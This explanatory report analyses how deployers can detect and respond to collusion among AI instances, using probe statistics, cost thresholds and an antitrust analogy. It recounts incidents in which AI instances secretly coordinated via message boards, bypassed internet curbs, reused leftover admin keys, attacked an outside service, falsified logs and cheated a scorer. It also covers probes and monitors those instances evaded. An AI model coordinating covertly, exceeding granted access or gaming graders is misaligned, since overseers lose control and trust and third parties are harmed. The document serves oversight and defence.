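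Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, with refusers among its innocent examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the two groups' prompts still differed by the sentence about refusing. When the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, AUROC fell to 0.61, so most of the probe's success had depended on the prompt.

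The fall was smaller in a second experiment on code review (to 0.75) and with two larger models (to 0.77 and 0.80). Deleting the text also gives the probe a kind of input that wasn't in its training data, which may explain some of the drop. But another result supports the same conclusion. The probe flagged 59% of runs in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it, compared with 90% of runs in which they did act. So if a deployer already knows about the instruction and wants to find out whether the agents followed it, an alarm is only about 1.5 times as likely when they did as when they didn't.

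A probe that responds to instructions can still be valuable, because an attacker might slip an instruction into a document that an agent reads, where the deployer would not see it. A probe might also detect a goal that came from training. To test this, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and left all mention of it out of the prompts. The strong probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the threshold chosen for 1% false alarms did not carry over to this setting, where it flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents.

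Conversations are often even less informative than activations. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best detector based on public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A lack of suspicious messages is therefore weak evidence that the instances aren't colluding.

#### A probe for the decision itself

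Mohsin and Rahman isolated the decision to collude by giving agents the instruction to collude and telling them they could choose whether to follow it. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart cannot rely on the instruction, because both groups received it. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 when the researchers deleted the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision.

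It is weak as an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the basic version caught 19% of attempts. Adding more kinds of innocent agents to the training data raised this to 45%, but the researchers describe these additions as exploratory, and 45% is the best result among the versions they report, so a fresh test could well give a lower figure. Training on more agents that had joined did not help. Agents that coordinated honestly in private caused the worst false alarms, which is a problem for any deployment that relies on authorised teamwork.

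### What an alarm means

An alarm from the best version of this probe has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.01, or 45. Suppose a deployer uses the probe on 100,000 groups of instances, of which 1 in 1,000 is colluding. The probe flags 45 of the 100 colluding groups. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest groups, which is 999. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, or 4.3%, are correct.

If 1 group in 100 colludes, then out of 100,000 groups the probe flags 450 of the 1,000 colluding groups and 990 of the 99,000 honest ones, so about 31% of the flagged groups are colluding.

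| Share of groups that collude | Probability of collusion after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 5.8% |

If the probe raises no alarm, the probability of collusion falls only a little, because the probe misses more than half of the colluding groups. At a base rate of 1 in 100, it falls from 1% to 0.6%.

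These calculations also assume that the recall (the share of colluding groups that the probe catches) and the false-alarm rate are right. With the basic version's recall of 19%, the chance of collusion after an alarm is 1.9% at the lower base rate and 16% at 1 in 100. The false-alarm rate can also drift. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their stronger probe between the voting and code-review tasks without resetting its threshold, false alarms rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. If the decision probe's false-alarm rate drifted to 4% and it still caught 45% of attempts, the chance of collusion after an alarm would be about 1.1% at the lower base rate and 10% at 1 in 100.

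Frequent scanning makes false alarms routine. The code-review company has 100 pairs of reviewers, so scanning each pair once a day would produce about one false alarm a day even if nobody colluded. The company also can't treat a second alarm from the same pair as another factor of 45. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the signs are independent both when the instances are coordinating and when they are not. A pair that sets off the probe because it shares notes honestly will probably set it off again tomorrow.

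An alarm justifies much more confidence that instances are coordinating when there is already another reason for suspicion. The company put the chance of copying at 25% after the rise in joint misses. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 45 would raise that to 94%.

The 45 may not apply to these reviewers, because it comes from agents that were instructed to collude, and nobody told the reviewers to copy one another. Mohsin and Rahman also tried a probe on published conversations where agents had begun colluding without being told to, and it did no better than chance. A simple count of the words used reached an AUROC of 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. The company would learn more from reading the shared notes.

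### Why nobody knows the base rate

The experiments can't be used to estimate the base rate of collusion because the researchers chose how many runs would contain colluders. About half of the runs do in NARCBench, and about a third do in Mohsin and Rahman's main comparison. Real incidents don't provide a base rate either. The wiki and the Hugging Face attack became public because people outside the company noticed them, and nobody has counted the comparable deployments in which nothing happened or nobody noticed.

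Experiments without an instruction to collude come closer, but their results depend heavily on the set-up. In one by Rose and colleagues, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds (48%), at least one agent accepted work it could not verify, but this rate applies only to a situation in which honest checking was impossible. The researchers could not tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement, and only 2 of the 229 cases contained any written reasoning about collusion. The best of their five detection methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance.

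A deployer could try to estimate the base rate of collusion from its own alarms. If a probe flags a share *a* of all groups, with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share that is colluding is (*a* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). For example, if the probe flags 1.2% of groups, with a recall of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 0.5% of the groups are colluding. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1.2%, none are, and if it is 0.8%, about 0.9% are. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take roughly 10,000 groups that the deployer knows to be honest. Few companies will have that many, and if some of the supposedly honest groups were colluding, the estimate would be wrong.

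The base rate also varies between deployments. Instances that have a shared store, an impossible task and a reward for solving it are more likely to coordinate than instances doing routine work with no channel between them. A deployer can at least start from its own history. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, instances had already used a message board for weeks, so a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would have been far too low.

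## What do separating, pausing and redesigning achieve, and what do they cost?

A deployer who cannot tell whether its instances are coordinating still has to choose a response, and the harm from being wrong depends heavily on which one it chooses. Closing a shared store may only slow the work, but stopping every instance can leave the people who rely on them without service.

To compare the code-review company's options, suppose its 100 pairs of reviewers check 2,000 changes a day with the shared notes. Without the notes, each review would take 20% longer, so the same pairs would check only 1,667 changes a day.

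### Separating the instances

To separate instances properly, a company has to give each one private storage and its own credentials (the logins and keys that determine what it can open). Private folders achieve little if every instance has a login that opens all of them. OpenAI's instances used a shared login to build their first message board. Separate credentials also let staff see which instance wrote what, and shut out one instance without disturbing the rest.

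The code-review company could make this change in an afternoon. If copying caused the rise in joint misses, joint misses should fall almost at once, and if staff later decide they were wrong, they can reconnect the store just as quickly. While the store is disconnected, the company loses 333 reviews a day, or about 2,300 a week, which is more than it would lose by pausing the whole fleet for a day.

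The loss is much greater when instances need one another's information. When Abrahamsson and colleagues replaced the shared store in their arithmetic experiment with private ones, joint success fell from nearly every run to none. If a company wanted its instances to pool what they knew, this change would have made the system useless.

A deployer can reduce this loss by leaving one supervised channel open. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. The code-review company could pass its notes through a filter that removes verdicts. Some hints about a verdict would probably get past the filter, so the company would be giving up some safety for efficiency.

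Separation also closes only the channels that staff know about. When OpenAI repaired its package store in early July, staff also stopped giving new work the shared login and limited the kinds of request that instances could make, which was in effect a partial separation. This seemed to work at first, and OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. But instances were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. Their next message board relied on a feature of the store that they had not used for messages before.

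There was also more than one channel to cut, since instances had exchanged messages through a second copy of the store on 17 June. When a separation fails, harm can follow quickly. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three independent investigators, reports that instances developed a general-purpose cheat for ExploitGym within four hours.

Cutting channels does not remove the inclination to use them. OpenAI believes that its models learned from the official collaboration tool that working together helps, and then applied this lesson where they had no such tool. Separation also does not stop instances from settling on the same option without communicating.

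### What happens when researchers step in

Experiments on interrupting groups of agents give some idea of what a company gains by interrupting and how often it interrupts needlessly. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) used a detective game for two agents. One knows what the culprit looks like, and the other has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone.

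A monitor measured how uncertain the agents were when they named a suspect, and estimated from this whether they would win. If the estimate fell too low, the program wiped the conversation and restarted the game. These are the results for one model, Qwen-2.5-72B:

| Intervention | Games won | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| One restart, best monitor | 70.1% | 31.7 |
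| Two restarts, best monitor | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Restart, worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Reset only the agent that set off the monitor | 56.6% | 20.1 |

With the worst monitor, the agents took 28% more turns and won barely more often, so intervening was worthwhile only when the alarm was informative. Resetting a single agent did not help, likely because its mistakes remained in the shared conversation, where both agents could still read them. A deployer who replaces one suspicious instance but keeps everything it wrote to a shared store may get a similarly poor result.

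Across three models and two versions of the game, the best monitors raised the share of wins by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest gain was 17.4 points, in a game with 14 suspects. In a second setting, where agents share a stock of fish and can ruin it by overfishing, one model preserved the stock in 55% of games instead of 35%. That comparison uses only 20 games, so the difference could easily be chance.

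Barbi and colleagues then read 50 of the cases in which the monitor had intervened. In 48%, an agent had given false information, and in another 28%, an agent had made some other recognisable mistake, such as asking about the same suspect repeatedly. They found no problem in the remaining 24%. With so few cases, the true share of needless interventions could be from about 14% to 37%.

The monitor was still worth having because a needless restart only made the game longer. Games with restarts took, on average, 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns as games without. A needless restart would do more harm if it threw away hours of a customer's work. The agents were also older models making honest mistakes, and a fresh start gives such agents a chance to do better. Instances that have a reason to collude could start colluding again after a restart.

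### Pausing the instances

A pause stops any coordination even if nobody has found a channel between the instances, which is its main advantage over separation. It also stops all the useful work the instances were doing.

Pausing the reviewers could make matters worse for the code-review company. Even if reviewers are copying verdicts, the pairs catch 94% of planted faults. If the company pauses them and lets engineers release changes without review, it will catch none of them. A pause makes the software safer only if the company also holds back releases or finds people to do the reviews.

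The disruption can outlast the pause, too. After two days without reviewers, 4,000 changes are waiting. If the fleet can review changes only 10% faster than new ones arrive, clearing the backlog takes 20 days. The company could launch more instances to catch up, but these would be copies of the model it suspects. The company also needs to save each instance's context before stopping it, or the instance will have to restart its review.

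#### Stopping is slower than it sounds

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI instance in a training run got around its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it was supposed to stop. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI already had a 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts.

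A rule like this works only if there is a way to carry it out. OpenAI is building tools to stop a given type of agent or task across the company, and to end tests automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

What instances write can also remain after those instances have stopped. On 19 July, instances of a different internal model in a separate test found keys that earlier instances had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator control. Stopping the earlier instances would not have prevented this unless someone had also cleared the store and replaced the keys.

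A pause also doesn't change what a model has learned, although a company that has kept earlier versions can go back to one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case from February. During the training of its Mythos Preview model, staff noticed it addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Because staff noticed early, Anthropic lost only three days of training when it changed the tasks and resumed from the earlier version. OpenAI's instances had been leaving each other notes for two weeks before anyone at the company saw the message board, so going back would probably have meant losing much more work.

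#### How long the 2026 pauses lasted

Several pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the summer pauses, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause.

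| What the company stopped | What prompted the pause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | The same | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The internet access on 20 September | 11 days |
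| Anthropic: higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold on 31 August |

The 11 days appear to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided later to pause the other work, so most of that work stopped for less than 11 days.

All four pauses followed confirmed incidents, so they show what a company loses by pausing, but not how often it would pause for a false alarm. A company may also lose less from a false alarm than these companies did, because they spent much of the time building new safeguards. A company that finds an innocent explanation after two days could resume on the third.

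In another respect, OpenAI's pauses understate the cost of pausing, because they affected only training and testing while its products stayed available. A company that pauses instances its customers depend on must also consider those customers' losses. OpenAI warns that the monitors on Astra will sometimes stop legitimate work by mistake, including work by people defending computer systems. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

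A pause also stops safety work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, but on 18 August a significant share of Astra's training and testing had still not moved. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly suspended its own tests too. Companies use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so a long pause may leave them knowing less about the risk that prompted it.

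### Redesigning the deployment

#### Removing what instances share

OpenAI first tried to repair its package store, then removed it from the research system after the attack. It also cut back the other connections through which models might reach the internet, but kept some for measuring performance, recording activity and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had AI agents attack its own defences, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service. The company decided to train its most advanced models without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes these offline systems.

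The agents also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, according to The Tribune. This result is the most relevant for a deployer who wants to prevent coordination, because it came after months of work on isolation. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, and that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that instances could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

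Redesign is slow and hard to reverse. Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April while it rebuilt the system behind them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a wider effort to strengthen its defences. Some measures use resources for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

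A redesign can be useful even if the suspicion of coordination was wrong. During its freeze, Anthropic found problems that needed fixing in more than 10% of its training tasks, ranging from broken tasks to ones that a model could cheat on.

#### Mixing models

The code-review company could pair reviewers from different developers to make them less likely to miss the same faults. In Li and Hai's statistical model, if two copies each miss 10% of faults, a typical pair will both miss about 6%. For an average pair of freely downloadable models from different families, that figure falls to about 3.9%.

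Whether this helps the company depends on why its reviewers' joint misses rose. The table applies these figures to those reviewers, assuming that the second model also misses 10% of faults on its own and that copying would continue at the same rate as long as the notes remained.

| Joint misses per 1,000 planted faults | If copying caused the rise | If the model update caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 60 | 60 |
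| Remove the shared notes | 30 | 60 |
| Pair different models, keep the notes | 65 | 39 |
| Pair different models and remove the notes | 39 | 39 |

If reviewers are copying verdicts, mixing models while keeping the notes doesn't help, because a copied mistake gets through regardless of which model made it. The result is slightly worse than before because the company's own copies had made unusually independent errors in past months, with only 30 joint misses, against 39 for an average mixed pair. The company should therefore test a second model on its own planted faults before buying it.

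Different models can also coordinate with each other, so using different models is not enough to keep instances from coordinating. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the message board alongside the research model behind most of the activity. Both models came from OpenAI, so this does not show how models from rival developers would behave.

#### Removing the motive

The Hugging Face incident points to unsolved tasks as a cause, one that has little to do with networks or logins. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the instances' board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved. Unreachable files had also started the trouble in May, although OpenAI had not intended to make those tasks impossible.

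Impossible tasks give instances a reason to look for help and also keep them working longer. OpenAI found that instances allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the board. The figures can't be used to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having more time to find the board. A deployer could address both by checking for impossible tasks and limiting how long an instance may keep trying.

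Anthropic now advises outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved in principle. It also has experimental evidence that training on bad tasks can change a model's behaviour. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. The experiment did not test whether such training makes instances more likely to coordinate.

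Deleting every unsolved task would be crude, because some may be solvable. OpenAI gave Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting with tempting shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had tried to use such shortcuts in 56% of tests. Astra never tried to use them, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. OpenAI would not have learned this if it had deleted the hardest tasks.

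An easier measure is to tell instances clearly what they may not do. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI compared the simple instructions it gives research models with the full setup it uses for Codex, which encourages models to stay within bounds. With the Codex setup, attempts to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous level. The setup differs in other ways too, so the instructions may not account for the whole drop. Anthropic adds that a boundary should be an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not a claim ("You do not have internet access"). Its own models had received a false claim of this kind, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

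Penalties are less dependable. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. The coordination nearly disappeared as the researchers raised the penalty for charging more than the market average, but in those simulations everyone could see the prices. OpenAI's training already penalised the behaviour that led to the September incident, and the instance did it anyway. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties can make agents too cautious to cooperate when cooperation is legitimate.

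Competition authorities often recommend sealed bids in auctions because open bidding lets cartel members signal to one another and punish anyone who breaks their agreement. The code-review company could similarly keep each verdict sealed until both reviewers have submitted theirs, while still letting them share ordinary notes about the code. If it rewards pairs for agreeing, it should stop. A reviewer could still leave a hint in the notes, but it would have less to gain.

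### How false alarms wear responders down

Besides interrupting work, frequent false alarms may lead people to respond more slowly to alarms or stop believing them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue.

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Its automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for human review, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how many flags reviewers dismissed, or whether earlier false alarms had made them sceptical. Overwork could explain the mistakes just as well. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more precise.

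If 1 group of instances in 1,000 is colluding, the best version of Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe gives about 22 false alarms for every correct one. If responders tire of the false alarms and start dismissing one alarm in five without looking, the company will investigate only 36% of colluding groups, even though the probe flags 45%.

Stricter rules can cause more needless pauses. OpenAI's 30-minute rule protects against the kind of hesitation seen in June, but it also forces a pause whenever staff cannot explain a severe alert in time. If most of these alerts prove harmless, researchers will want to raise the alert threshold or find reasons to dismiss alerts. A company that adopts such a rule should therefore record how many of its pauses were needless and use the results to improve its monitors.

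### What a hasty response can destroy

Staff who rush to remove a threat may also remove the evidence of what happened. When OpenAI took its package store offline on 5 July, it copied the stored data before rebuilding. Its later timeline includes a file that an instance wrote to the old store on 20 April, which OpenAI might not have found if it had wiped everything.

Preserved files also led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face. Instances had used an account at another company to store material from their attacks. OpenAI arranged for the files to be preserved and removed from public view. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face logins among them, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those logins during its own response. If someone had deleted the files to contain the damage, the companies might have taken longer to discover that they were investigating the same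 attack.

Evidence can be dangerous to leave in place, as it was when later instances found the keys in the store. Responders should copy it somewhere no instance can reach and then remove the original. They should also collect records from systems outside the instances' control. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found transcripts in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. Comparing transcripts with independent network or storage logs would help expose such differences.

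For the code-review company, the most valuable evidence is in the shared notes. If one reviewer wrote down a verdict and its partner opened that note before giving the same verdict, the notes and access logs together could show it. Deleting the notes would stop the copying but also erase this record. Before changing anything, staff should copy the notes, the logs and the reviewers' contexts, which might take an hour. They should also avoid reversing the model update on the same day they delete the notes, because if joint misses then fell back to 30, nobody could tell which change caused the drop.

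## How probable must coordination be before a response is worth its cost?

A response can be right even when coordination is unlikely, provided its downsides are small and it might prevent a great deal of harm. The *action threshold* is the probability of coordination above which a response has a lower expected loss than a milder one. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

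### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the instances are coordinating, and *H* the harm they would do in a week if they were and nobody intervened. A response costs *c* a week whether or not the suspicion is right, and averts a share *a* of the harm. The expected weekly costs are:

- continuing: *pH*
- responding: *c* + *p*(1 − *a*)*H*

Responding is cheaper when *c* is less than *paH*, which means when

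*p* > *c* / (*aH*)

Suppose a company's AI code reviewers would do $2 million of harm a week if they were coordinating. Separating them costs $20,000 a week in slower reviews and would avert 70% of the harm, since they might find another channel. Separation is worth its cost if the probability of coordination is above $20,000/(0.70 × $2,000,000), or about 1.4%. The company should separate the reviewers even if it is 98% sure that they aren't coordinating.

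Doctors reason in much the same way about treating a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should withhold treatment, test further or treat at once. A common formula for the treatment threshold divides the harm of treating a healthy patient by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of treating a sick one. For the reviewers, a needless separation costs $20,000 and a needed one has a net benefit of $1,380,000, which again gives a threshold of 1.4%.

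### Choosing between two responses

A response that beats continuing may still be worse than a different response. If a stronger response costs *c*₂ and averts a share *a*₂ of the harm, and a milder one costs *c*₁ and averts *a*₁, the stronger one is better when

*p* > (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / ((*a*₂ − *a*₁)*H*)

Suppose pausing the reviewers costs $100,000 a week, including the cost of delayed releases, and averts 95% of the harm. (Passwords or notes that the instances left behind could still cause some.) A pause costs $80,000 more than separation and averts another 25% of the harm, or $500,000. It is better than separation only when *p* exceeds 80/500, or 16%.

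Pausing has a lower expected cost than continuing when the probability of coordination is above 5.3%. A manager who considered only those two options would therefore pause at a probability of 10%, at an expected cost of $110,000 a week, although separation would have an expected cost of only $80,000.

A redesign is harder to compare because the company pays for most of it once. At $600,000, it costs as much as six weeks of pausing. If the company would otherwise pause the reviewers until the suspicion is resolved, and the redesign works immediately and averts 95% of the harm, as a pause does, then it costs less than pausing if the suspicion lasts longer than six weeks. If the redesign takes three weeks to build and the reviewers stay paused meanwhile, the break-even point moves to nine weeks.

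If the company would otherwise separate the reviewers, the break-even point also depends on *p*, because separation prevents less of the harm than a redesign does. Each week, a finished redesign saves the $20,000 cost of separation and prevents an additional $500,000 × *p* of expected harm. At a probability of 4.3%, the redesign pays for itself in about 14 weeks. A suspicion that staff could resolve within a few days would not justify that expense, though a redesign may have other benefits.

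### What an alarm justifies

An alarm from the best version of Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe would be correct 4.3% of the time if 1 group in 1,000 colludes, and 31% of the time if 1 in 100 does. The table applies the 4.3% and 31% probabilities to the reviewers, and adds 1% and 10% for comparison.

| Expected cost, thousands of dollars a week | *p* = 1% | *p* = 4.3% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
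| Continue | **20** | 86 | 200 | 620 |
| Separate | 26 | **46** | **80** | 206 |
| Pause | 101 | 104 | 110 | **131** |

If the probability of coordination is 4.3%, the company should separate the reviewers, and pausing them would be worse than doing nothing. About 22 of every 23 such separations would be false alarms. Those 22 would cost $440,000 in total if each lasted a week, but the one correct separation would avert $1.4 million of harm. At 31%, the company should pause the reviewers.

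If the probe's false-alarm rate rose to 4%, these probabilities would fall to about 1.1% and 10%. The company should then continue in the first case and separate the instances in the second.

An alarm can be strong enough to justify one response but too weak to justify another. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) recommends a stricter alarm setting for halting an agent, although its strict setting caught only 26% of leaking runs by the time of the first leak.

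Choosing the wrong option near a threshold costs little, because the two options have nearly the same expected cost there. At a probability of 14%, pausing instead of separating would waste only $10,000 a week, so the company gains little by arguing over whether the probability is 14% or 18%.

It could also separate only the pair that set off the alarm. If one pair accounts for a hundredth of both the cost and the harm, the threshold stays at 1.4%, because both parts of the fraction shrink equally. But if the pair has been coordinating with others, separating it alone would prevent less of the harm, and the threshold would be higher.

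### How far the answer depends on the harm

The harm is the least certain number in the calculation, and the thresholds move in inverse proportion to it. If *H* doubles, they halve.

| Harm if coordinating, thousands of dollars a week | Separating beats continuing above | Pausing beats separating above | Best choice at 4.3% | Best choice at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14% | Never | Continue | Separate |
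| 500 | 5.7% | 64% | Continue | Separate |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | Separate | Separate |
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 16% | Separate | Pause |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3.2% | Pause | Pause |

If the probability of coordination is 4.3%, separation is the best choice for any harm between about $660,000 and $7.4 million a week, so the company's original estimate of $2 million could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction without changing the decision. At 31%, there is less room for error, because separation becomes the better choice if the harm is below about $1 million a week.

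The threshold for pausing also depends on what a pause costs. If the backlog of unreviewed changes raised that cost from $100,000 to $200,000 a week, pausing would be better than separating the instances only if the probability of coordination were above 36%. An alarm that implies a 31% probability would then no longer justify a pause.

An average harm of $2 million can also combine two very different possibilities. Copied verdicts let through about 30 more of every 1,000 faults. If 1 in 100 of the 14,000 changes a week contains a serious fault, copying releases about four more serious faults a week, which cost about $500,000 at $120,000 each. The 4.3% could consist of a 4.2% chance of such copying and a 0.1% chance of something much worse, costing $65 million. The expected harm would still be $86,000 a week, but three quarters of it would come from the 0.1% chance.

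A sign that points only to the milder behaviour therefore justifies a milder response. After joint misses rose, the company put the chance of copying at 25%. If it suspects only copying, the harm is about $500,000 a week, and it should separate the reviewers rather than pause them. It would have a stronger case for pausing them if it found them sharing passwords.

*Removable Defects* (2026) presents the same trade-off as a general rule for automated systems that must either act or refer a decision to someone else, and credits the rule to Chow (1957, 1970). The best threshold depends on how much a false alarm wastes and how much harm a miss does, so it should change when the stakes change. A threshold that made sense when the reviewers could only comment on code would be too lax if the company later let them release it.

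### Which mistake is worse?

Courts have faced a similar choice for decades in antitrust law, which forbids firms to suppress competition. A court can wrongly condemn cooperation that benefits customers or wrongly excuse cooperation that harms them. In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) argued that courts should prefer to err by excusing questionable practices. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) found that his view was still deeply embedded in antitrust law.

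Easterbrook's best-known argument is that markets eventually correct a court's mistake when it excuses a monopoly, because the monopoly's high prices attract new competitors, but not when it condemns a useful practice. Other firms then have to avoid the practice as well, and its benefit may be lost for good. He acknowledged that the market's correction could take a long time.

He also argued that because most cooperation is beneficial, even a fairly accurate court will condemn more harmless arrangements than harmful ones. Suppose 5% of "tying" arrangements, which make customers buy one product to get another, are harmful, and courts misjudge 10% of all cases. Out of 1,000 arrangements, they would correctly condemn 45 and wrongly condemn 95.

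His remaining argument is that condemning a useful practice tends to do more harm than allowing a monopoly. The practice can lower the cost of every unit a firm makes, while a monopoly does harm only to the extent that it reduces output.

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepted error-cost analysis but disputed the assumptions that Easterbrook and later conservatives put into it. He argued that weighing the harm from errors is neutral in itself, and favours leniency only if missed violations correct themselves faster than bad rulings do.

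Baker cited a study by Levenstein and Suslow of 81 international cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up markets. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it. Bad antitrust rulings can be temporary too. The US Supreme Court effectively reversed one of its own after seven years and another after ten, and lower courts and Congress can limit the damage in the meantime.

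The cartel figures cover only cartels that authorities discovered and convicted. Some cartels that collapsed quickly may have gone undiscovered, which would make eight years too high as an average for all cartels, but some very durable cartels may have gone undiscovered too. Baker pointed to a working paper that generally supports drawing conclusions from discovered cartels. Even if the true average is somewhat below eight years, it is long enough to undermine the assumption that markets reliably correct the problem.

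#### What carries over to AI instances

A deployer can usually reverse a mistaken separation much faster than a court can reverse a ruling. The code-review company would not recover the reviews it had lost, but it would stop losing more once it reconnected the notes. A redesign is harder to reverse, because staff may build other systems around it and forget to ask whether the original suspicion was right. Engineers who have seen one shared store removed may also avoid building another, even where instances have good reason to work together. Easterbrook and Baker both have a similar worry, that a wrong decision discourages useful conduct well beyond the case itself.

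Easterbrook argues that most cooperation is harmless, and this is probably true of AI instances too. But a deployer has already counted this in the base rate, so raising the threshold for the same reason would count it twice.

His point about how far losses spread applies fairly well to the reviewers. Separating them slows every review, while copying does harm only when both members of a pair miss a fault. But one missed fault may do far more harm than thousands of slow reviews, so the company still has to compare the total harm from each.

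Easterbrook wanted courts to ask first whether firms had enough market power to hurt anyone, which he summed up as "No power, no problem." Although he was lenient about other conduct, he would have condemned cartels that had this power and fixed prices without producing anything in return. A deployer could likewise start by asking what its instances can damage. With the costs above, separation is never worth its cost if the possible harm is below about $29,000 a week, however strong the evidence of coordination.

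### Does missed coordination correct itself?

If coordination between instances tended to collapse on its own, *H* would be smaller and deployers could wait longer before acting. If the reviewers' coordination faded fast enough to halve the week's harm, the thresholds would double to 2.9% and 32%. The company would still separate at 4.3%, but it would no longer pause at 31%.

Cartels are unstable partly because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. There is little sign of that incentive in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instances with impossible tasks had a common objective, since one method of fooling the automatic scorer would have helped them all. An instance lost nothing by sharing a method, whereas a firm that shares customers with its rivals loses sales.

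Some instances gave up their own runs to help the others, though this was not always a great sacrifice, because some believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an illegitimate answer. The group also did things that no instance could have done alone.

Easterbrook expected new competitors to break up monopolies, but there was no equivalent among the AI instances either. When OpenAI launched more instances on 10 and 11 July, many of them joined the message board. The instance that started the board passed its work to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget, which then organised hundreds of others. The instances also developed rules for managing shared projects, including ways to claim a task or tell others to stop.

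A market also tends to eliminate methods that do not work, but the instances spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. They could not easily learn from failure because submitting an answer ended an instance's run, and the scorer judged the answer only afterwards.

A participant might also have reported the others. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, quotes three instances that considered warning humans, but says the independent investigators found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 instances on the board tried to. Some instances refused to join the attack, but refusing without telling a human does not help a deployer who is not reading the transcripts.

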